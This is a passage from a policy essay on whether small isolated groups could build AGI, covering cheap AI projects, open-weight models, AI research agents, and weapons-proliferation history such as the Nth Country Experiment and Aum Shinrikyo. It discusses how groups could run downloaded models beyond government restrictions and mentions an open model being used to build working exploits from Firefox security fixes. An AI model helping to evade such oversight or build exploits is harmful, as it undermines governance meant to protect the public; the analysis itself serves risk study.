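TRM solved 44.6 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7.8 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.0 and 4.9 percent, and DeepSeek's R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many weights as TRM, got 15.8 and 1.3 percent. Grok 4 did better than TRM, with 66.7 and 16.0 percent.

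Training took about three days on four H100s, which would cost about $580 at $2 per chip per hour. An RTX 5090 would need about two months for the same computation, if the job fitted in its memory. The $580 doesn't cover her other experiments, including several ideas she lists as failures, and two Canadian research organizations provided computing resources. She also improved on an existing design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which another team had published a few months earlier. HRM already worked by repeated revision, and TRM is a simpler and better version of it. Like AlexNet, TRM belongs at starting point 3, since it learned from public puzzles and didn't use weights from an existing model.

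VentureBeat quotes Jolicoeur-Martineau as calling it "a trap" to think that hard tasks require huge models that a big corporation has spent millions on. She has shown that some hard tasks don't, and her result is good evidence that the right structure can replace an enormous number of weights.

But a high score on these puzzles doesn't mean that TRM has general ability:

- It can't read, write or hold a conversation. It turns one grid into another.
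- It learns a separate label for each puzzle, so it has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt that puzzle.
- The version that did best on hard Sudokus, with 87.4 percent, scored zero on mazes. A different version got 85.3 percent on mazes but only 74.7 percent on Sudokus.
- Part of the score comes from solving 1,000 recolored, rotated or shifted copies of each puzzle and taking the most common answer. A later analysis, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), found that voting adds about 11 percentage points to the accuracy of the first guess.

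Models also tend to score lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones. HRM's developers reported 41 percent on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but the model scored 32 percent when ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the tests, checked it on hidden ones. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), Ronan McGovern trained a TRM that scored 10 percent on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 6.67 percent on hidden ones. The Decoder's description of TRM as a promising building block for reasoning tasks, and not a replacement for language models, seems about right.

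Large models have since scored far higher. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, the best verified score was 72.9 percent as of February 2026, and newer models have very likely passed it, given how well they do on ARC-AGI-3.

### s1

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team of ten mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, started instead from a finished language model. In *s1*, they looked for the simplest way to make a model reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

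The team began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking generated reasoning and an answer for each question. The team then removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade their answers, and picked 1,000 varied examples for training. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave much worse results.

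The fine-tuned model, s1-32B, solved 17 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high school students. The original Qwen model solved 8, and Gemini solved 18. The fine-tuned model also beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, in mathematics, but it scored lower on PhD-level science questions, at 59.6 percent compared with 73.3 percent.

The $14 excludes nearly everything the project depended on, including the training of the Qwen model. Olmo 3, which is the same size as the Qwen model, took about 1.4 million chip-hours to train, or 200,000 times as many as the s1 run. The $14 also excludes Gemini's training, the 59,029 answers Gemini generated, the grading by Claude, the team's other experiments and ten people's time. The project belongs at starting point 4, but it also used two closed models.

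The 1,000 examples probably taught the model to use abilities it already had. The team graded only 53.6 percent of the example solutions as correct, yet training on them raised the model's competition score from 8 problems to 15. That improvement would be hard to explain if the model were learning its mathematics from the examples.

Part of the method was controlling how long the model reasoned. When the model was about to stop, the program added the word "Wait" to keep it going, which raised its competition score from 15 problems to 17. The program could also cut the reasoning short. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from these cuts, which lowered the scores of the shorter runs. Models like o1 learn through reinforcement learning to reason for longer and reach higher scores than before,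 so s1's improvement resembled o1's but mostly had a different cause.

### Johan Land's ARC-AGI-2 system

In February 2026 an independent researcher held first place on ARC-AGI-2 without training a model. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the program, which sends each puzzle to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models make up to 29 attempts between them, some using the grids as text, some using a picture, and some writing code to solve the puzzle. If the first eight attempts mostly agree, the program stops there. Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each picks the two answers most likely to be right. A points system turns these picks into the final two guesses.

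Reading the reasoning matters because on hard puzzles the most common answer is often wrong. On one puzzle, the judges picked the only correct attempt, even though 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another.

The system scored 72.9 percent on hidden puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle. The next best entry, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2 percent at $15.72. Land developed the system over several months, using AI tools to help design it and write the code. A full run on the 120 public puzzles cost about $2,400.

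Most of the ability still came from the companies' models. On the public set, the system solved 128 test grids with its judges, seven more than it would have with a simple majority vote. Land also depended on the companies' servers. In his public run, 84 percent of requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of usage limits, timeouts and server errors. For the official test, OpenAI's privacy settings prevented the model from running and correcting its code, so he had to use a weaker version of that step.

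This is starting point 5, except that he rented the models instead of running his own copies. He submitted the system in December 2025, and by the time he wrote the paper, new models had narrowed his lead at a fraction of the cost. On ARC-AGI-1, where his system scored 94.5 percent at $11.40 per puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored higher by itself at $0.52 per puzzle.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a broadly capable model, without starting from another developer's model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it performed comparably to leading closed models such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The full run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which the company priced at $5.576 million by assuming $2 per chip-hour. Eight H800s running at the same speed would need about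 40 years to complete the same training.

DeepSeek used little computing by the standards of large companies. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many, on more powerful chips (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). DeepSeek's figures, which some people have questioned, fit what other developers report. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives 2.1 million chip-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and about 6 million for Apertus-70B. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict DeepSeek's requirement and got 2.5 million, so the company seems to have trained efficiently, but not with less computing than the usual methods need.

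The $5.576 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report says it excludes earlier research and experiments. The company hasn't published a total for those, but the report describes some of the experiments. To check that training would work with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the team trained two models twice, once in each format. One had 16 billion weights and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had 230 billion weights and was trained on about 0.9 trillion. If the larger model needed a third as much chip time per token as V3, since it had about a third of the weights, each of its runs took around 55,000 chip-hours, or over nine months on an eight-chip server. In another experiment, a single choice about how to round numbers ruined the training of a 16-billion-weight model.

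The final run also depended on DeepSeek's earlier models. The company had already tested the main parts of the design in DeepSeek-V2, and V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models. The report lists about 200 contributors, roughly 150 of them in research and engineering. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem" and that the problem was restrictions on advanced chips.

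Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. When big companies test such methods in "small" experiments, they may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get.

### What the small teams added

| Project | People | Computing | Result | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | Two gaming cards, about six days per run | Won the 2012 ImageNet contest | 3 |
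| TRM | 1 | Four H100s, three days | 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 | 3 |
| s1 | 10 | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | 17 of 30 competition problems | 4 |
| Land's system | 1 | Companies' servers, $2,400 per full run | 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 200 | 2,048 H800s, about two months | Comparable to GPT-4o | 2, plus its own data and earlier models |

None of these projects began at starting point 1. Only DeepSeek began near starting point 2, and it wasn't a small team.

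The small teams mostly contributed good ideas for using what already existed. Krizhevsky and Sutskever combined a neglected method with a new collection of pictures, and Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified a design that its inventors had made too complicated. The s1 team found that 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough, and Land found a better way to choose between answers. They could test these ideas cheaply because other people had already paid for the data or the models.

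AlexNet and TRM, the two small projects that trained a network from scratch, produced narrow systems, while the two with general systems got their generality from a company's model. Small groups can also train language models from scratch, as nanochat shows, but so far only weak ones. Hugging Face's *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes volunteers who took turns training a model with 2.7 billion weights, one graphics chip at a time. They used about 90 H100-hours, a published design and 5.2 billion tokens of public text, roughly a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining text.

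No small team in these cases built a broadly capable system without starting from an existing one. That doesn't rule out a small team discovering a much better algorithm, since AlexNet shows that outsiders sometimes see what most experts have missed.

### Failed projects leave little record

These projects are famous because they worked. Nobody counts the people who spent a year training networks at home without success, so we can't work out a success rate from the famous cases.

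Contests are an exception, because they record how many people tried. ARC Prize's 2025 competition received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams and limited how much computing power each entry could use. According to ARC Prize's list of winners, first place scored 24.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2, third place 12.6 percent and fourth place 6.7 percent. Nobody won the grand prize. Very few teams did well, even though the puzzle test was well defined and they had prize money to compete for and plenty of published code to build on. TRM took first place in a separate contest for papers, which had 90 submissions.

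The record is also biased against small groups, because successful ones often don't stay small. Google bought the company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Their later work counts as that of large companies, although they might have done some of it on their own. A group that kept its results secret wouldn't appear in the record.

For anyone trying to prevent basement AGI, the chance that at least one group succeeds matters more than a typical group's chance. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 10 percent. But the chances probably aren't independent. If every group lacks the same algorithm or the same computing power, nearly all will fail for the same reason, and adding more groups won't raise the probability much. If someone then publishes the missing algorithm,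 many could succeed at about the same time.

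## What do published models and AI research agents give an isolated group?

A trained model is the most valuable thing a small group can get from others. The group can improve the model or use it as a research assistant. How much this helps depends on how good the published models are and how much of the work still needs a data center.

### Why running a model takes so few chips

Peter Barnett of MIRI estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Most of the difference comes from how much text each job involves. Olmo 3 needs about 64 billion operations to produce a token, and its training took about 10<sup>24</sup>:

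10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens

So training took as much arithmetic as writing 16 trillion tokens. A machine writing 1,000 tokens a second would need about 500 years to write that many. Developers want to finish training in weeks, so they need thousands of chips working together. Someone who only wants to use the model needs only one small machine.

Training also takes more memory than running the model. The usual training methods store each weight, the next adjustment to it and running averages of past adjustments, which together take about 16 bytes per weight. Running the model takes one or two bytes per weight, or less with compression. Training a model with a trillion weights would fill the memory of about 200 H100s.

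Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody has to repeat this work. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The eight-H100 server would need 58 years for that, but anyone can download the result. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and Grok 4 scores 147.4. A group that downloads Kimi K2.5 therefore gets roughly what xAI had six months earlier, although the margins of error are several points wide. Kimi K2.5's training run was also nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4's by Epoch's estimates, but Epoch calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative.

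The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that it is hard to verify that a model has been deleted, even if its developer never published it. Developers train with many copies of the weights on different chips and save more copies along the way, and no one has found a way to prove to a rival government that none are left. If a developer shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they couldn't be sure they had succeeded.

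### How far published models trail the frontier

Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. A lag of four months therefore doesn't mean that open models will match today's best model four months from now, because the distance to the current leader can be much larger than the lag suggests.

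The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. The overall estimate in October 2025 was about three months, so open models don't seem to be catching up. These comparisons include only models that the public can try. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic has finished training at least three newer models since July 2026 without releasing them, so open models are further behind the best existing systems than these estimates show.

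Published models, whose weights are free, are still good enough for difficult technical work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. Epoch's researchers also used GLM 5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

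### What runs in a basement

A terabyte of weights would fit on two eight-H100 servers, which have 640 gigabytes of memory each, and the wiring of a large house could power both. Thirty-two RTX 5090s could also barely hold it, for $160,000 at recent prices, though they would draw about 18 kilowatts and exchange data slowly.

A group could spend less on hardware by storing each weight with half as many bits. This halves the memory needed and lets the model fit on one server, but loses some accuracy. A patient group could also use a single computer with a terabyte of ordinary memory. The largest open models are mixtures of experts, which leave most of their weights unused for each token, so such a computer might manage a few tokens per second. That is enough for one person to ask questions, but far too slow to run many agents.

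A single gaming card can only run a much smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch's index includes a newer case. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9, which OpenAI's o3 had passed about ten months earlier, in April 2025. At four bits per weight, a model of that size takes about 18 gigabytes, which fits in the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090.

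This is only one model, and its true score could be anywhere from 141 to 151. Compressing it for a gaming card might also lower the score. The best closed model that month, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. A person with one good gaming PC can therefore probably run a model about as capable as the best ones of a year ago, and a group with one or two servers can run the best open models.

### What a group can add by further training

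Post-training takes little enough compute for a small group to do. DeepSeek reported that it took about 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, not counting the R1 models. Eight similar chips could do that much in under a month. A standard way to save memory is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones.

It is less clear whether further training creates new abilities. The s1 project suggests that it mostly brings out what a model can already do, while Ivanov's comparison suggests that post-training adds a great deal, at least when companies do it.

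Both can be true, because making a skill reliable can look the same as creating it, as in Byrnes's example of the 20-step problem. But the model has to get the answer right occasionally before reinforcement learning can teach it anything, and how rare those successes can be depends on computing power. Suppose a model of Olmo 3's size runs on eight H100s at 10 percent of their peak:

8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per token) = 12,500 tokens per second

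If each attempt at a problem takes 10,000 tokens and the model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the server needs a little over two hours for one success. At one success in a billion tries, it needs about 25 years. A company with 100,000 chips could get that one success in less than a day, so it can bring out abilities that a basement group would never see.

Distillation avoids the search for solutions, since the teacher model supplies ones that the student model would hardly ever find on its own. An isolated group can distill a large open model into one that fits on a gaming card, and if it also has access to a closed model, it can transfer some of that model's skill to its own. But distillation can't make the group's model better than its best teacher, so going further takes research.

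### Agents that do the engineering but not the research

AGI builders mostly lack research, so agents might be the most important thing available to an isolated group. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was built for. The papers' original authors graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

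For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 in model credit, rented graphics chips and full internet access. It surveyed the literature, did all of the engineering, repaired crashing machines, used hundreds of chip-hours on real experiments and wrote up the results. Its success at engineering surprised the team, because nine of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about engineering beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

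The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, often close to the original authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or made-up datasets. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also asked for criticism from AI reviewers, who found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most damning, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

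OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways when it was given one of the questions. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. I think the study is good evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026, but weak evidence of how long their limits will last.

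Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents beat human experts, including at speeding up the training of GPT-2-sized models. An eight-chip server can run that kind of experiment. So if AGI needs thousands of small improvements that show up on small models, agents could already find some of them in a basement. They would help much less with a missing idea like the one Byrnes expects, because nobody can score progress toward an unknown algorithm. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the companies' progress depends on open-ended research rather than improving a score.

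### What agents do inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research. Its index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed along with a list of more than sixty AI research tasks. The scale runs from level 0, where AI does nothing, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

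Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Over 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

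Anthropic arrived at these percentages by having AI examine internal records, such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company warned that the field has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. The percentages also don't measure speed. If AI leads the easy tasks, the company might not be moving much faster.

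METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80 percent of the current speedup to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Most of the progress still came from people working with AI's help, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

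METR also cautioned that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. An earlier review by METR (2026) had likewise found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Outsiders can't properly check the new assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

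In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company removed it because explaining exactly what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster. An isolated group can download a model that is months old, but it doesn't get Anthropic's method for organizing 30,000 agents into a research staff.

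### Experiments still need chips

The basement server above produces 12,500 tokens per second, enough for about 250 agents if each writes 50 tokens per second, or fewer if they spend much of their time reading long files. Anthropic has more than a hundred times as many agents on one platform. The basement group's agents would also take up the whole server, leaving no chips to run the experiments they propose.

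A simple formula shows why more research labor may not help much. If a share *s* of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments and agents make everything else *k* times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments and the rest of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. If waiting takes up 90 percent of the time, the project goes only 1.1 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much time a program saves when one part of it runs faster. The Decoder reports a similar effect at Anthropic, where Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. A group with one server and 250 tireless researchers would probably spend nearly all its time waiting for experiments.

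Research labor can partly replace chips, because better researchers choose better experiments. If Byrnes is right that progress toward brain-like AGI comes from toy models, each experiment might take minutes, and extra researchers would help a lot. For language models, though, small tests can be misleading because some methods help only in large training runs.

The evidence on how far labor can replace chips is indirect. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speedup, so extra research labor seems to help a company that already has enormous computing power. But the company's experiments and agents run on that computing power too, so this is weak evidence about a group without it. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its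 mind several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left so much of their budget unused that they seem to have lacked judgment rather than computing power, and more chips wouldn't have saved their papers. A better researcher might have answered the question with the same chips, but even a very good one eventually runs out of things to learn from small experiments. Anthropic similarly thinks that computing power would limit the pace of its own progress if AI took over all the work of improving itself.

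### If research stops before or after the first automated researcher

If governments stop AI research before anyone publishes a model that can do the research alone, an isolated group would have the existing papers, the best open weights released by then and agents that are very good at engineering. A few people could test ideas as fast as a much larger team. But they would have to supply the ideas and notice when an approach had failed. They would get no better models later, so their progress would still depend mainly on their own talent.

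If human research is banned after somebody publishes such a model, any group with a server can still use the model to do research, drawing on every published paper, without recruiting anyone. Barnett warns that just running a model like this could produce rapid algorithmic progress, which would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. Governments would then have to control who runs models instead of who trains them, and running one takes only a few chips.

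How quickly an isolated group could then reach AGI depends on what is missing. If 250 agents each worked as well and as fast as a human researcher, they could do 30 person-years of work, Byrnes's upper limit for the last stretch, in about six weeks. If the work took a million person-years, they would need 4,000 years. Both figures ignore the time experiments take, so even in the first case a group with a single server might need far longer than six weeks.

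As of November 2026, we are probably still in the first situation. Anthropic reports no area of its research where Claude works fully on its own, and according to McCandlish's statement, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern", but defines it as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. These companies have better models than anyone can download, so a published model that could automate AI research would be a surprise.

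This could change soon. Paul Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. But some experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in *When AI Builds AI* from Georgetown University's research center CSET, saw AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. If a closed model becomes able to automate the work and open models keep lagging behind closed ones by as much as they have recently, an open model might follow within about four to seven months of the closed model's release.

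People may not notice when this happens. A model's abilities can improve after its release as users retrain it or write better software for it, so a model that can't do research when it is published might be able to a year later on the same server. Barnett notes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to start such a process.

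## Have small groups built other dangerous technologies from published knowledge?

Attempts to repeat a large program's work with published science and few resources go back further in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons than in AI. An American weapons laboratory once tested how far a few physicists could get with a library, and a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists actually tried to make weapons.

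### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about which country would be the next to get nuclear weapons, and called this the "Nth country problem". In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs such weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design one using only published literature. Robert Selden, also a new PhD, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that the three started without training in several areas of physics that weapon designers use. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has collected the surviving documents.

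Their task was to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield", which meant that a few such bombs would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations and experiments, but the staff used only open information and volunteered nothing. According to James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the reports, the staff would answer a question correctly without mentioning that the physicists were on the wrong track. All communication was in writing, so that nobody could give anything away with a facial expression. Some secrets may still have reached the physicists, who listed possible security leaks that censors have since blacked out.

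They submitted their final design in December 1966. Dobson and colleagues estimated the total effort at about three person-years, almost half of it spent on reports and other documentation, so the design itself took little more than one and a half person-years. They had also chosen a harder type of bomb than necessary, partly because the problem appealed to them more, and said they could have finished an easier one much sooner.

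Nobody built the device. Livermore's own designers checked it with computer programs the three had never had, and in April 1967 the laboratory gave the three the results of a "hypothetical test". Decades later Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Fulton called the design "workable" in a State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*.

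Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, is much less impressed in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He points out that the censors removed nearly all of the laboratory's evaluation. In what remains, the reviewers say that their calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects a yield of a few kilotons at most, if the bomb worked at all, though he calls this a hunch. He also wrote that nothing in the 1967 summary suggested anyone but the three physicists thought the design would work. The 1969 report, which the government released later, partly counters his doubts, because Frank states in it that the experiment succeeded. But it is even more heavily censored, so outsiders still can't judge how good the design was.

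The experiment also tested only the part of building a bomb that two or three people could do at their desks. It left out engineering, fabrication and producing the nuclear material, which Dobson and colleagues describe as the first major technical problem. The 1967 summary put the cost of the plants to make the material at around $60 million, close to $600 million in today's money, plus about $10 million a year for several hundred workers and fuel. The National Security Archive still considers access to this material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

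When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since Livermore chose its researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, though that is still a lot of people. The physicists thought one great advantage they had over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who designed the first bombs, was knowing from the start that a bomb could be built. They also had two decades of published work on the relevant science.

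### Skills that nobody has written down

Frank doubted that official blueprints would be enough for another country, and thought most technical people would say that understanding is much harder to pass on. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the same idea in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* to argue that the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on through practice, such as riding a bicycle, which few cyclists could explain. They reasoned that if designing nuclear weapons depends on such skill, and designers stop working without training successors, the skill dies with them. Textbook physics would survive, but anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to go through something like the original invention.

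Much of their evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a bomb. They summarize it in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article:

- The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, expected the design to be easy once they had the material. One future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to bother joining Los Alamos for that reason. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.
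- In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.
- Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended in a noticeably different design.
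- American designers insisted in interviews that their computer programs, some with up to a million lines of code, didn't replace human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the country had full experience.

Livermore's early history fits this account. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) notes that when the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because the new laboratory was also deliberately trying unfamiliar designs.

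A more general weakness of the copying cases is that the time spent learning to design a bomb is hard to separate from the time spent building the industry to make one. During its four years, the Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war. Pakistan would be a cleaner test if news reports are right that China gave it blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis says the gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one.

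The main criticism is that lost or missing skill only causes delay. The Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan all eventually succeeded. Dennis concludes that a program without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is "not a show stopper". Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. The Nth Country Experiment also supports the criticism, at least for design, but it can't refute Mackenzie and Spinardi because it ended before anyone had to make anything.

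Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, and now laboratories buy a machine. This is a problem for the idea of uninvention, since a skill built into a product doesn't disappear when its inventors retire.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the cult sprayed what it believed to be a deadly toxin near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament that year. The substance was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighborhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt.

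Its chemical program did kill people. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. By the cult's own standards this was a partial success, because it had been trying for years to kill far more people.

Rosenau (2001) notes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the cult had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and concludes that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) conducted the fullest investigation, *Aum Shinrikyo*, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, their investigation drew on long interviews with key members,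 some of them on death row.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who led the study, attributes the difference between the two programs to the skills they required. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. So tacit knowledge was a bigger obstacle to the cult's biological program than to its chemical one.

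The comparison is useful because the cult's money, leadership and motives were the same in both programs, so they can't explain the different results. But different people ran each program, and perhaps the cult's biologists were worse than its chemists. Few other cases are available for comparison. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only one other known non-state effort of this kind, the anthrax letters sent to American news organizations and politicians in 2001. The FBI blamed the letters on a scientist who had worked with anthrax for years at an army laboratory, which would fit Danzig's explanation.

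Bleek also found that repeated failure did not discourage the cult. A group that keeps trying through five years of failure has many chances to get something right or switch to an easier method.

### What carries over to AI

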